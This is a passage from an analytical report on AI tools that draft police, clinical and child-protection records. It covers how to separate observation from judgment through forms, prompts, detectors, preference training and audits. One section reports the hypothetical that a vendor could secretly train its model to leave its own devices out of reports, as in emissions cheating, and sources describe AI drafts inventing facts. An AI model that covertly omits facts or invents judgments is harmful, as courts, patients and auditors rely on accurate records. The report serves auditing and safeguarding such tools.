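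Emergency restraint in a hospital resembles police force, and racial disparities make a detailed record more important. *Comparing Disparate Application of Physical Restraints on Patients* examined mental health emergencies at two San Francisco hospitals. After adjustment, the odds of restraint were 1.54 times as high for Black patients as for Asian patients, whom staff restrained least. *Use of ‘acute behavioural disturbance’ in mental health records* examined London records for a label that describes extreme agitation, which staff may treat as a medical emergency. Among people assessed by acute teams, the label appeared in Black people's notes at more than twice the rate in White people's.

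Neither study can show how many of those patients were dangerous, and a label alone won't help anyone find out. A reviewer needs to know what the patient did, what staff tried first, and who decided that restraint was necessary.

Child-protection records need two parts. The account of the visit should describe only behavior and conditions in the home, since a parent who is frightened of losing a child can easily seem hostile. But the social worker also has to judge the child's safety, and the agency and perhaps a court will rely on that judgment. Keeping it in its own section, in the worker's words, prevents it from influencing the account of the visit.

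A school principal deciding what to do about a fight needs to know who did what and in what order. A teacher's theory that a boy wanted attention may stay in his file for years, and the record can quote the boy's own reasons instead.

| Record | Rule | What the draft should contain | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police stop | Behavior-only | What the officer saw and heard before the stop, and a quotation giving the officer's reason for it | Suspicion must rest on specific facts, and "nervous" is easy to add afterwards |
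| Use of force | Attributed judgment | Both people's actions in order, then the threat the officer perceived, from an account recorded before the officer saw the video or draft | A court may have to decide whether the officer's belief was reasonable |
| Emergency restraint | Attributed judgment | The patient's actions, what staff tried first, who judged the patient dangerous and why, and any checklist score with the behavior behind it | Reviewers must assess the decision, and restraint falls unequally on different groups |
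| Psychiatric note | Attributed judgment | The patient's own words about mood, the behavior, and the clinician's description of affect, left blank until the clinician supplies it | The clinician's impression is part of the examination |
| Child-protection visit | Behavior-only for the visit, attributed judgment for the safety assessment | What people did and said, conditions in the home that the microphone missed, and a separate assessment in the worker's words | Fear can look like hostility, but the agency needs the worker's judgment of risk |
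| School incident | Behavior-only | Who did what, what happened just before, and quotations from the pupils | Discipline can rest on conduct, and a label can follow a child for years |

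## Training a model to keep observation and judgment apart

An agency that has chosen a rule for each kind of record still has to get a model to follow it. A fixed output format takes the least work. The other options are written instructions, a detector that flags judgments, and retraining on example drafts. A vendor can do all of these, but an agency that buys a finished product may control only a few settings.

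### Separate fields

A model that writes prose directly can merge an act, a guess and someone's opinion into one sentence. If it first has to fill in a form for each event, it must give a source for every claim. Here is one entry for the invented encounter between Mr. Dunn and Officer Hale.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Mr. Dunn took one fast step toward Officer Hale with his right hand out. |
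| Source and time | Body-camera video, 9:14:07 p.m. |
| Quoted words | None |
| Attributed perception | Officer Hale: "I thought he was going for my gun." Recorded statement, 9:52 p.m. |
| Officer only | [Officer Hale: what did you see, hear, smell or feel that the recording lacks?] |

Ordinary software can check much of this. It can reject an event that has no time, search the transcript for each quotation, and confirm that the person credited with a perception gave a statement. It can also block the model from writing in the last field. But it can't detect when an entry like "Mr. Dunn became hostile, 9:14:07 p.m." puts a judgment in the event field.

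The finished record can print the entries in order. If a model rewrites them as prose, it could still combine the step and Hale's fear into "he threatened her".

Some police tools already use blanks. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang et al., 2025) describes Axon's drafting system, which makes the officer edit every bracketed placeholder before continuing. Truleo's drafts have similar blanks, according to the COPS Office. Axon's officers also enter the type of incident and the severity of the charge, but the system withholds both from the language model to keep conclusions about the suspect out of the draft. This is a good idea because a model told the charge is assault may describe every movement as part of an attack.

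This protection may be weaker in Axon's own records software. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), drafts made there include any data the officer has already entered elsewhere in the report, possibly including the alleged offense.

Blanks mark missing information but don't identify which of the other words are the model's interpretation. In a sample draft printed in Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*, a driver stopped in a school zone "acknowledged the infraction". The sample doesn't include the driver's words. If they were "Sorry, I didn't know it was 25," the draft reports an apology as something close to a confession. A field for quoted words would prevent this.

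Draft One also makes it hard to attribute perceptions. Officers can type or dictate extra details before the model writes, and Axon encourages them to think of these as "an informal memo for your eyes only", which the software will polish and work into the narrative. An officer who types "guy was hostile" could get back "the driver was hostile", with no indication of whose judgment that was. Axon doesn't store what the officer typed or dictated, so nobody can later check whether the officer or the software chose the word. Agencies can now save the original AI draft, but this setting is off by default and doesn't save the officer's input.

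Drafts are in the first person unless an agency changes the setting, so a model's guess can be worded as "I observed". Third-person drafts at least make it clearer who is supposed to have perceived what.

Axon also advises officers to say what they observe out loud during a call. This could help because it records who perceived something and when, before any draft can influence the perception. But the draft then has to attribute the statement to the officer. Criminal Legal News' *AI-Generated Police Reports Must Have Guardrails* asks what would appear in a draft after an officer shouts "the suspect has a gun!" With separate fields, the shout goes under quoted words with the officer's name. "He had a gun" goes under events only if the video shows a gun or someone reports seeing or finding one.

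The officer-only field should appear before the draft. In the RTI International podcast, the criminologist Ian Adams recommended using a language model only to organize the notes or spoken account that the officer supplies. The officer then works through every sentence.

### Instructions

Police software companies rarely publish their prompts, the background instructions a model receives with each job. Anthony Berghammer, the data scientist on the RTI International podcast, called them part of each vendor's "secret sauce". Kulkarni and colleagues write that their prompt contains detailed instructions about quality and safety, but don't print it.

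An Axon manager told Police Magazine that in Draft One "the creativity is turned down to zero". This probably refers to temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely word. At zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely word, which makes drafts more repeatable but not necessarily more factual. If "refused" is the most likely verb after any mention of an ambulance leaving without a patient, the model will write "refused" nearly every time. Huang and colleagues ran all nine of their models at temperature zero, and stigmatizing language still changed the models' treatment choices.

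A prompt for the attributed-judgment rule could look like this:

> 1. Use only the recording, transcript and statements provided. List the events in order, with a source and time for each.
> 2. Describe words, movements and sounds. Do not sum up anyone's manner, character or state of mind, whether unfavorably ("hostile") or favorably ("cooperative").
> 3. Do not say what anyone wanted or meant. Replace "refused" with the request and the reply, and "resisted" with each person's movements.
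> 4. If someone in the sources stated a perception, record it under that person's name, next to the behavior it was based on.
> 5. State recorded facts plainly, without adding "appeared to" or "allegedly".
> 6. Always include weapons, threats, injuries, medical needs, and any force used, with who used it and with what device.
> 7. If a detail is missing, do not guess. Write a question for the person who would know.

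For the behavior-only rule, item 4 would allow perceptions only in direct quotation.

Item 6 is included because a model told to remove bad language may remove facts too. Huang and colleagues published the full prompt they wrote for neutralizing medical notes. It allows the model to delete wording only if it is both stigmatizing and clinically irrelevant, so the model has to decide what is relevant. The method worked poorly. Nobody knows how much this contributed, but a list of facts that must stay gives the model less to decide.

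### A detector for judgments

A second program can check each sentence of the draft and flag those that contain judgments. The closest evidence comes from medicine. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (Chen, Alfred and Cohen, 2025) tested several ways to find stigmatizing language in 5,043 sentences from a Boston hospital's discharge summaries. Every sentence contained a suspect word, such as "agitated", and human annotators had decided whether it was stigmatizing in context.

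When Chen and colleagues asked five open models only whether a sentence conveyed stigma, the models were right 69 percent of the time on average. Accuracy rose to 81 percent when the prompt listed five signs of stigmatizing language, such as questioning the patient's credibility, and pointed to the suspect word. The study tested detection rather than drafting, but the result is a reason to name specific words in a drafting prompt instead of asking the model to be neutral.

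Labeled examples improved the results further, as these F1 scores (out of 100) show.

| Best detector of each kind | Labeled sentences used | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 0 | 86 |
| Prompt with examples | 32 | 90 |
| Smaller model trained for the task | 3,543 | 93 |

The trained model caught 91 percent of the stigmatizing sentences, and 95 percent of its flags were right. The model with 32 examples caught 94 percent, but only 86 percent of its flags were right. It may still be the better choice if a person reviews every flag, because the reviewer can dismiss a false flag in a few seconds, while a missed judgment ends up in the record.

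The trained models also performed less evenly across patient groups. The share of stigmatizing language they caught differed by up to 11 percentage points between one age group and the middle of the range, while the prompted models' gaps by age, sex and race were all under 2 points. Current models may be more accurate than any of these. The hospital's data rules barred the researchers from using cloud-based models such as GPT-4, so they used small models they could run themselves.

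A detector's flags will be less reliable on ordinary drafts, because 64 percent of the test sentences were stigmatizing and ordinary drafts contain a smaller share. A detector that catches 91 percent of judgments and wrongly flags 5 percent of other sentences would raise 586 correct flags and 18 false ones in 1,000 sentences like those in the study. In 1,000 draft sentences containing only 50 judgments, it would raise about 46 correct flags and 48 false ones. The real number of false flags could be lower, since most ordinary sentences contain no suspect word and should be easy to classify correctly.

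Stigma is also narrower than judgment. The annotators didn't count sentences that conveyed empathy, so a detector trained on their labels would probably not flag "understandably frustrated". It also wouldn't be trained to flag "pleasant", which isn't stigmatizing. To detect judgment, an agency would have to label its own sentences using the three questions about recordings, perceivers and motives. This might take an afternoon, since 32 examples were enough to come close to the trained model's performance.

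Once the detector flags a sentence, the drafting model should go back to the recording and the statements, because a model told only to make the sentence neutral may invent details. If no source supports the judgment, the model should delete it, and if the sources are unclear, it should leave a question for the officer or clinician.

### Neutral notes that lose facts

Research on neutralizing text offers examples of loaded and neutral wording, but copying them could teach a model the wrong lesson. The pairs below paraphrase notes from an experiment by Huang and colleagues. The last column shows the wording the behavior-only rule would require, if what happened in the visit supported it.

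| Stigmatizing note | Neutral note | Behavior-only version |
|---|---|---|
| He flinches at any light touch. | He is tender to light touch. | He flinched when the doctor pressed lightly on his neck. |
| He claims not to have drunk for 18 months. | He has not drunk for 18 months. | He said he had not drunk for 18 months. |
| He looks tired and irritable. | He looks tired. | He yawned twice. He told the doctor to "hurry up". |
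| He refuses to exercise unless he gets pregabalin. | He is eager to try pregabalin so that he can exercise. | He asked for pregabalin and said he could not exercise without something for the pain. |

In the first pair, the stigmatizing note is closer to an observation than the neutral one. The neutral note about drinking presents the patient's own report as fact, although he wants a liver transplant and his doctors may need to know whether anyone has confirmed it. He has cirrhosis, and irritability can be an early sign that liver disease is affecting the brain, so omitting the irritability could hide a medical warning. The two notes about pregabalin just attribute different motives to him.

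Training a model on these pairs unchanged would teach it to prefer kind judgments to harsh ones. A developer would first need to rewrite the neutral notes to follow the agency's rule.

### Training on pairs of drafts

In preference training, reviewers compare two drafts describing the same events, and the developer adjusts the model itself to make drafts like the preferred one more likely.

Suppose a recording shows a teacher asking a boy named Leo for his phone. The preferred draft is: "Ms. Park asked Leo for his phone. He said, 'My mom's in surgery,' and kept it in his hand." What the model learns from this draft depends on which rejected draft it is paired with.

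| Rejected draft | Lesson |
|---|---|
| Leo defiantly refused to hand over his phone. | Leave out judgments, including those in verbs. |
| Leo was polite but kept his phone. | Leave out favorable judgments too. |
| Leo kept his phone when Ms. Park asked for it. | Keep the person's explanation. |
| Leo appeared to keep his phone and allegedly mentioned his mother. | Don't hedge recorded facts. |
| Leo clutched his phone and backed away. | Don't invent behavior. |

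The reviewers need the recording to tell the true version from the invented one, because both sound equally observable. The developer should also vary the length of the drafts. If the preferred draft is always longer, the model may just learn to write more.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a simple way to train on such pairs. Earlier methods first trained a separate reward model to predict which answers people would prefer, then used reinforcement learning to raise the main model's reward. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips both steps and minimizes this loss:

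L = −E [ log σ ( β log [π<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>w</sub>|x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y<sub>w</sub>|x)] − β log [π<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>l</sub>|x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y<sub>l</sub>|x)] ) ]

- x is the input, here the recording, transcript and statements.
- y<sub>w</sub> is the preferred draft and y<sub>l</sub> is the rejected one.
- π<sub>θ</sub>(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to draft y for input x.
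- π<sub>ref</sub>(y|x) is the probability that the reference model, a frozen copy from before this training, gives to the same draft.
- β is a positive number that controls how strongly training holds the model to the reference.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.
- E means the average over all pairs, and the minus sign makes the loss fall as the model comes to favor the preferred drafts.

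The formula follows from two assumptions. The first is that each draft has a reward r, and the chance that a reviewer prefers one draft to another is σ of the difference between their rewards. The second is that the ideal model maximizes reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues show that the reward must then be β log (π/π<sub>ref</sub>) plus a term that depends only on the input. Both drafts have the same input, so that term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, leaving the expression inside σ.

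At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both ratios are 1, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If β is 0.5 and training makes the preferred draft four times as likely as before and the rejected draft a quarter as likely, the expression inside σ becomes 0.5 × (log 4 − log ¼) = 1.39, σ rises to 0.80, and the loss falls to 0.22. If β were 0.1, the same change would raise σ to only 0.57, so training would keep pushing the model further from the reference.

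The loss depends only on how the two drafts' probabilities change relative to each other. It would also fall to 0.22 if the preferred draft became half as likely and the rejected draft one thirty-second as likely. In that case, the model would avoid "defiantly refused" without becoming any more likely to write what happened. Developers should therefore track the probability of the preferred drafts as well as the loss.

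Each training step gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. When the researchers removed this weighting, the model's output could degenerate. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as much simpler and more stable than reinforcement learning. In the original experiments, it controlled the sentiment of text better than a leading reinforcement learning method, and matched or beat it on summaries and dialogue. Those models had at most 6 billion parameters, and the tasks didn't include police or clinical records, so an agency would still need evidence from its own drafts.

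### Three scores for a draft

Before scoring a draft, two people should watch the recording, read the statements, and list the events that a later reader would need. They should do this without seeing the draft, so that it can't influence the list. Three scores then cover the main ways a draft can go wrong:

- **Events kept** is the number of listed events that appear in the draft, divided by the number on the list.
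- **Unsupported judgments** is the number of judgments in the draft that nobody in the sources expressed, divided by all the judgments in the draft.
- **Correct credit** is the number of perceptions credited to the person who expressed them, divided by all the perceptions that the draft credits to someone.

Suppose a model drafts this account of an incident in an emergency department:

> Mr. Reed asked how much longer he would wait. He refused to sit down, paced in front of the desk and said loudly, "I've been here six hours." Nurse Ortiz found him agitated and confused. Guard Cole took hold of Mr. Reed's arm because he thought Mr. Reed was about to swing. Mr. Reed aggressively pulled it away.

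| Event on the list | In the draft? |
|---|---|
| Mr. Reed asked how much longer he would wait. | Yes |
| The clerk told him to sit down. | No |
| He paced in front of the desk. | Yes |
| He said loudly, "I've been here six hours." | Yes |
| Cole took hold of his arm. | Yes |
| He pulled the arm away. | Yes |
| His sister said he had not had insulin since morning. | No |
| Ortiz checked his blood sugar. | No |

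| Judgment in the draft | Who expressed it | Whom the draft credits |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | Nobody | Nobody |
| Agitated | Ortiz | Ortiz |
| Confused | The sister | Ortiz |
| About to swing | Cole | Cole |
| Aggressively | Nobody | Nobody |

The draft keeps 5 of 8 events (63 percent), 2 of its 5 judgments are unsupported (40 percent), and it credits 2 of 3 perceptions correctly (67 percent). A version that scores 100, 0 and 100 percent is possible:

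> Mr. Reed asked how much longer he would wait, and the clerk told him to sit down. He paced in front of the desk and said loudly, "I've been here six hours." Nurse Ortiz said she found him agitated. Guard Cole took hold of his arm, and Cole said he thought Mr. Reed was about to swing. Mr. Reed pulled his arm away. His sister said he seemed confused and had not had insulin since morning. Ortiz checked his blood sugar.

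A draft can have a high average score despite a dangerous omission. Leaving out the missed insulin lowers the first score by only 12.5 points, even though it may explain everything else Mr. Reed did. A draft that omits anything on the list of facts that must stay, such as a medical need, should fail regardless of its scores. A model can also avoid unsupported judgments by writing almost nothing, so evaluators should read all three scores together. Under the behavior-only rule, a draft should contain no judgments outside quotations, and a count of such judgments replaces the second score.

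Axon's own study of report quality measured something close to unsupported judgments. Twenty-four outside experts rated 59 reports that officers had written alone and 59 that officers had edited from Draft One drafts. They scored objectivity from 1 to 5, with lower scores for reports that contained more opinions without a stated justification. The officers' own reports averaged 4.11 and the AI-assisted ones 4.12, and the neutrality scores were just as close. But the experts rated the text of the reports, and the study's description of the procedure doesn't mention recordings, without which they couldn't have told an invented justification from a real one.

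The study also found fewer "very active" words about suspects, such as "run", in the AI-assisted reports (an adjusted count of 0.76, compared with 1.9). Axon suggests that this may better support the presumption of innocence. But running is observable, and in *Illinois v. Wardlow* it helped decide whether a stop was legal. A tool that wrote "left" whenever someone ran would score better on this measure but omit the fact that the person ran.

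### How the separation fails

A model can follow the format and most of the instructions but still include a judgment, or leave out something important while avoiding one. The evidence for these failures varies.

| Failure | What the sources support | What the draft contains | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment moves into a verb | The ambulance left without her. | She refused transport. | Observed in an AI draft, frequency unknown |
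| Safety information disappears | He said he would hit the next person who touched him. | He asked for space. | Expected, with similar losses in experts' neutral notes |
| A hedge replaces a fact | He threw the cup. | He appeared to throw the cup. | Expected |
| A judgment becomes stronger | The officer called him "upset". | Officer Hale found him hostile. | Expected |
| An unstated judgment selects the events | He shouted after Hale pushed him. | He shouted. | Expected |

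Verbs are the best-documented problem, because of the Carnegie Mellon case in which a model invented an assault victim's refusal. The Federation of American Scientists memo reports that error rates differed between AI products and between types of report, but gives no figures for this kind of error. Banning adjectives could make such errors more common, since a model that can't write "uncooperative" may write "refused" instead. A detector therefore has to check verbs too.

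A model trained to separate observation from judgment may also learn to leave out anything that makes a person look bad, including threats and medical symptoms that matter for safety. For example, it might delete "he said he would hit the next person who touched him" from a note, leaving the next nurse less safe. Even the behavior-only rule would keep that sentence, because it is an observation. Training pairs in which the rejected draft omits a threat should help prevent this.

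A model penalized in any way for unsupported claims will probably hedge, because "appeared to" makes almost every sentence harder to refute. But Huang and colleagues list "appears to be", "reportedly" and "supposedly" among the markers of doubt, the type of stigmatizing language that lowered models' treatment scores most. A model trained to avoid judgments could therefore end up casting doubt on everyone it writes about.

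A model may also strengthen judgments as it summarizes. A contributor to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) warns that generative AI tends to increase sentiment in either direction, which could amplify slight biases in an officer's wording. Calder and colleagues warn that models could repeat victim-blaming language from their training text or from officers' statements. Neither source measures how often this happens. Keeping the officer's exact words next to each attributed perception would at least let a reader notice when the model has changed the wording.

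The hardest failure to catch is a biased selection of events. Suppose the words "stop resisting" lead a model to treat the encounter as a fight. It may keep the man's shout and his fast step but omit the push that came before them and his remark about the cold. Every remaining sentence is an observation, so the detector flags nothing. It may help to have one step list the events without access to the charge or anyone's opinion, and a later step write the record from the whole list. But the first step still involves choosing which events to list, so the only firm check is to compare its list with one made by people who have watched the recording.

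### Who sets the house style

Whoever writes the prompt and chooses the preferred drafts decides how thousands of records will describe people. For police reports, that is largely the vendor. Stanley (2026) argues in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* that vendors may have an interest in what the reports contain. Axon, for example, sells Tasers, drones and body cameras as well as Draft One, and a report on a Taser incident could affect how the public and the courts see Tasers.

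Stanley's main evidence is a training slideshow from Vigilant Solutions, which sold license plate readers. The slideshow recommended that police leave the readers out of their reports where possible. Motorola Solutions bought Vigilant in 2019 and now sells its own AI report-writing product. A company in that position could train its model to omit its technology from reports, without needing to persuade officers to do it. Stanley compares this to Volkswagen's use of hidden software to cheat on emissions tests.

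Stanley doubts that any company is doing this yet, and the Vigilant slideshow advised people, not an AI system. A vendor caught doing it would also risk its reputation and contracts. But vendors have a motive and an opportunity, which is enough to justify checking. Outsiders currently have little to check, because companies keep their prompts and training data private.

Agencies also shape the wording. Axon is building a feature that learns an agency's preferred terminology by comparing AI drafts with the final reports and keeping only the changes that occur in more than 60 percent of them. Axon says these rules cover style and formatting, not content, but terminology can carry a judgment. If officers in a department that mostly writes up traffic stops usually add "cooperative" when a driver hands over a license, the software could learn this as a style rule. The threshold would probably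 filter out words such as "resisted", which few reports contain, unless an agency drafts mainly use-of-force reports.

Axon can review the learned rules before the agency sees them. Within six hours, it deletes its temporary copies of the drafts and reports, along with the rules it drew from each pair. The original files stay unchanged in their own systems, but tracing a rule back to the edits that produced it would be hard without the working copies. An agency should at least read its rules before turning them on and reject any that describe a person's manner or motives.

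Vendors' own habits are harder for an agency to remove. The agency can ask in the contract for the prompt, the reviewers' instructions, and a sample of the preferred and rejected drafts. It can also have defense lawyers and people from the communities it polices help choose the preferred drafts, since officers may not notice what "resisted" leaves out. A draft can omit the Taser without breaking any rule about adjectives, so the agency's list of facts that must stay should name every device the vendor sells.

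## Testing the drafts and the edits people make

An agency can test a drafting tool without seeing the vendor's prompt or training data if it has the recordings, the drafts and the signed records. Auditors first test the model by checking each judgment in a sample of drafts against the recording, and then by running swap tests. Finally, they test the officers, clinicians or social workers who edit the drafts by comparing each draft with the signed version.

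### How many drafts to sample

Auditors should draw drafts at random from everything the tool produced, including drafts that nobody used. Someone who wasn't at the encounter should rate them, because a doctor who wrongly thought a patient was hostile is unlikely to mark "hostile" as bias. In a two-month pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, however, 31 physicians who used an ambient scribe for 7,545 notes rated 356 of their own for omissions, accidental inclusions, hallucinations and bias. Their method of scoring each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it is worth copying.

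Finding a difference between groups takes a large sample. Suppose that 6 percent of records about one group contain a negative characterization, compared with 4 percent for another group. The number of records needed from each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.06 × 0.94 + 0.04 × 0.96] / (0.06 − 0.04)² ≈ 1,860

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so if the groups had the same rate, the audit would wrongly report a difference 5 percent of the time. The 0.84 gives the audit an 80 percent chance (its power) of detecting the difference if the true rates are 6 and 4 percent. The terms in square brackets reflect how much the two rates vary by chance.

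The number of records needed rises quickly as the gap shrinks. Distinguishing a rate of 8 percent from one of 4 percent takes about 550 records per group, but distinguishing 5 percent from 4 percent takes about 6,740. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office produced just over 3,000 Draft One reports in four months, so even a large agency may need to collect reports for much of a year.

The formula also assumes that records are independent, but an officer who likes the word "hostile" will use it repeatedly. If each officer contributes 20 records to a group's sample and the correlation between one officer's records is 0.05, the agency may have to multiply the sample size by 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, raising it from 1,860 to about 3,630.

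Even a clear gap between 6 and 4 percent doesn't show that the model is biased, because people in the first group may have shouted more often, or officers may have treated them worse. Auditors need the recordings to determine what caused the gap.

### Checking each judgment against the recording

For each judgment in a draft, the auditor looks in the sources for a person who expressed it, then checks whether the behavior described next to it happened. The three scores for events kept, unsupported judgments and correct credit can summarize the results.

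At 20 minutes per record, checking 3,720 records would take 1,240 hours. A more realistic plan is to have software count suspect words in the full sample and have people check perhaps 200 drafts against recordings. The smaller sample can reveal common problems but can't rule out rare ones. If auditors find no invented judgments in 200 drafts, the true share of drafts with one could still be as high as 1.5 percent. (When a sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by its size gives an approximate 95 percent upper limit.)

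According to the Federation of American Scientists memo, Boulder's police department audited AI-generated reports by comparing them with video each month, while Oklahoma City's compared them with reports that officers wrote. Boulder's method is better for finding false judgments, because an officer and a model can both call a calm man hostile.

Auditors also have to decide what counts as an error, and this choice can greatly change the results. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had three commercial ambient scribes write 565 notes from the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none with real patients. One AI model proposed errors, two others tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements between those two. After this review, 31 percent of the notes had at least one confirmed error.

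Two of the scribes recorded patients' accounts as examination findings. On one telephone call, the clinician said an examination would normally come next but wasn't possible, yet the note had a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. This is the same mistake as changing "his sister said he seemed confused" to "he was confused".

The researchers then took 1,295 of the possible errors and changed only the instructions to the AI reviewer. The reviewer confirmed 9.3 percent of them under the strict instructions and 79.0 percent under lenient ones. If an agency changed its instructions between audits, its drafting tool could appear much worse or much better without having changed. The agency should therefore write down its standard for confirming errors, with examples of borderline cases, and use it for every group and every later audit.

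Human auditors need testing too. When Fox and colleagues gave a physician 30 possible errors to check, the physician agreed that 29 were errors. An independent clinician agreed with all 16 in a second set. The AI reviewers had rejected 13 of those 46 items. Perhaps nearly all 46 were errors, or perhaps clinicians tend to agree when asked whether a suspicious passage is wrong. Mixing in passages that an earlier team found accurate would help an agency tell which.

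Having a language model do the whole check would save time, but it could miss many omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper, found that AI reviewers had particular trouble noticing what a note left out. The researchers tried five kinds of fix, including different prompts and more votes per note, but none made the reviewers reliable enough to use on single notes. A model can help look for the source of a word like "agitated", but a person still has to list the events that the draft should contain.

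### Running swap tests

The recording check can show that a judgment has no source, but not whether the model would have made the same judgment about someone else. A swap test checks this by changing the person's group or dialect while keeping the events the same.

The scripts should mostly describe ambiguous behavior, such as a man pacing or a woman giving short answers. The emergency-call experiment suggests that a test made up of scripts about stabbings could miss most of the bias.

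Auditors should run the test as follows:

1. Write an account of an incident and make a second version that differs only in the name, pronouns, stated race or dialect.
2. Have the tool draft a record from each version several times, because its wording may vary even when the input doesn't.
3. Draft from the first version again as a control. If two sets of drafts about the same person differ as much as drafts about different people, the difference is probably chance.
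4. Have people who don't know which version they are reading mark the judgments, both favorable and unfavorable, and the events that each draft leaves out.

The fourth step includes omissions because a model can treat people unequally without insulting anyone, as Gemma did when it left out women's care needs.

Dialect is harder to swap than a name. Turning "he be late" in African American Vernacular English into "he is late" drops the sense of "usually", which changes the facts. Fluent speakers should confirm that both versions mean the same thing and sound equally angry or friendly. If the product works from audio, the test should also start from audio, or it will miss errors that the speech recognizer makes with some accents.

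Auditors should also check that the draft kept the identity given in the script. When names were inaudible or nobody stated a patient's sex, the scribes that Fox and colleagues tested often made up the missing detail. One called a patient who had given his name as John Smith "a 32-year-old woman". If a tool makes this error during a swap test, the auditors may be comparing two drafts about women.

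Both drafts in a swap test describe the same events, so the test needs fewer cases than a comparison of real records. Suppose negative characterizations again appear in 6 percent of the first group's drafts and 4 percent of the second's. Suppose also that both drafts contain one in 3 percent of pairs, only the first group's draft does in another 3 percent, and only the second group's does in 1 percent. About 780 pairs would then give 80 percent power, while a comparison of real records would need 1,860 per group. Each pair has to describe a different incident, because results from running 50 scripts many times, however precise, would be a poor guide to the agency's other cases.

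### Comparing drafts with signed records

In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) carried out the last step of the audit on a large scale at the University of California, Irvine. Between late 2023 and mid-2025, clinicians at its outpatient clinics tried two commercial ambient scribes. They could insert up to four AI-drafted sections into a note, such as the history of the illness or the treatment plan, and edit them before signing.

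The researchers checked 66,297 drafted sections and their signed versions for 251 stigmatizing terms. At least one term appeared in 21.4 percent of the drafts and 24.0 percent of the signed sections.

| | No listed term in signed section | Listed term in signed section |
|---|---|---|
| No listed term in draft | 48,016 | 4,074 |
| Listed term in draft | 2,371 | 11,836 |

The table shows that clinicians removed every listed term from 2,371 sections but added at least one to 4,074 that had none. If they were equally likely to do either, each number would be about 3,220, and a gap this large would almost never occur by chance. In total, clinicians removed 4,014 uses of listed terms and added 7,253. They kept all the listed terms in 77 percent of the AI drafts that had any.

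The results suggest that the clinicians were a bigger problem than the AI only if the counts are taken at face value. The word list counts terms regardless of context, and many of the most common ones are often harmless. "Control" made up 35 percent of the listed terms found in the drafts, but a note can use it to say that someone's blood pressure is under control. "Failure" is counted when it appears in "heart failure", and so is "non-alcoholic", which is part of the name of a liver disease.

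The changes in individual words give a better idea of what the clinicians did.

| Term | Uses in drafts | Uses in signed sections |
|---|---|---|
| control | 6,935 | 6,404 |
| believes | 3,440 | 3,251 |
| declined | 1,222 | 1,639 |
| aggressive | 377 | 356 |
| states | 360 | 1,674 |
| agitated | 43 | 51 |
| apparently | 38 or fewer | 1,148 |

Signed sections contained 3,239 more uses of listed terms than the drafts did, and "states" and "apparently" account for about three-quarters of the increase. "She states that the pain is worse" may cast slight doubt on her, but it also identifies her as the source, which the attributed-judgment rule requires. "Apparently" is harder to defend. "Aggressive" became slightly less common, and some of its uses may have described a treatment or a tumor rather than a patient.

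Words about refusal give more reason for concern. Clinicians added "refused" 109 times and removed it 12 times, and they added "declined" 593 times and removed it 229 times. Some of these edits may have corrected the draft by recording an offer the patient had turned down. Checking this would require listening to the visits, but Zhou and colleagues compared only the text.

The study also didn't look at patients' race, sex or age, so it can't show whether editing affected some groups more than others. It had no comparison with notes written without AI, so clinicians may have used these words just as often before. The researchers excluded 32,034 drafts, about a third of the total, because the signed section was empty. If clinicians tended to throw out the worst drafts, the remaining ones would make the AI look better than it was.

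The study is good evidence that editing doesn't reliably clean up a draft, but weak evidence that clinicians made the notes more hostile. An agency that repeats the study should take a few hundred of the added and removed terms, read each in its sentence, and check it against the recording.

### When the first draft is gone

This comparison is possible only if the software keeps its drafts, because a signed report doesn't show whether the model or an officer chose a word. Suppose two police departments both call people "hostile" in 6 percent of their signed reports. In the first, the model put the word in 6 percent of drafts and officers left it there. In the second, the model used it in 1 percent of drafts and officers added the rest. The first department needs to fix its software and get officers to edit more carefully, while the second needs to look at how its officers describe people.

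In a roundtable quoted by the EFF, an Axon product manager said Draft One doesn't store the original draft "by design", because the company didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers. Another Axon representative argued that nobody expects an officer using a word processor to save every version of a report. But Draft One writes a draft of the report, which a word processor doesn't do. The EFF replies that an AI draft and an officer's edits come from two different parties and should arguably count as two records.

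The logs that the EFF examined recorded when an officer requested a draft, signed the acknowledgment or changed a setting, but not which words the officer changed, so they can't replace the missing text. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, couldn't list the reports that officers had written with Draft One. Axon also told a Colorado department about a bug that had let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting a draft unread at least three times.

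Running the recording through the software again wouldn't reliably recover the draft. The model may word it differently the second time, and the vendor may have updated the model since. Fox and colleagues couldn't get a version number for any of the three scribes they tested.

An agency that wants to audit its records should turn on Draft One's optional setting for saving original drafts from the first day, even where the law doesn't require it. It should also keep the recording, transcript, date and model version, along with whatever the officer typed or dictated, which Draft One doesn't save.

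### What reviewers notice

Most rules for these tools rely on a person to check the draft, and this can work well for some errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, which helps an editor find them. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that clinicians who edit ambient scribes' drafts often correct names, doses and test details.

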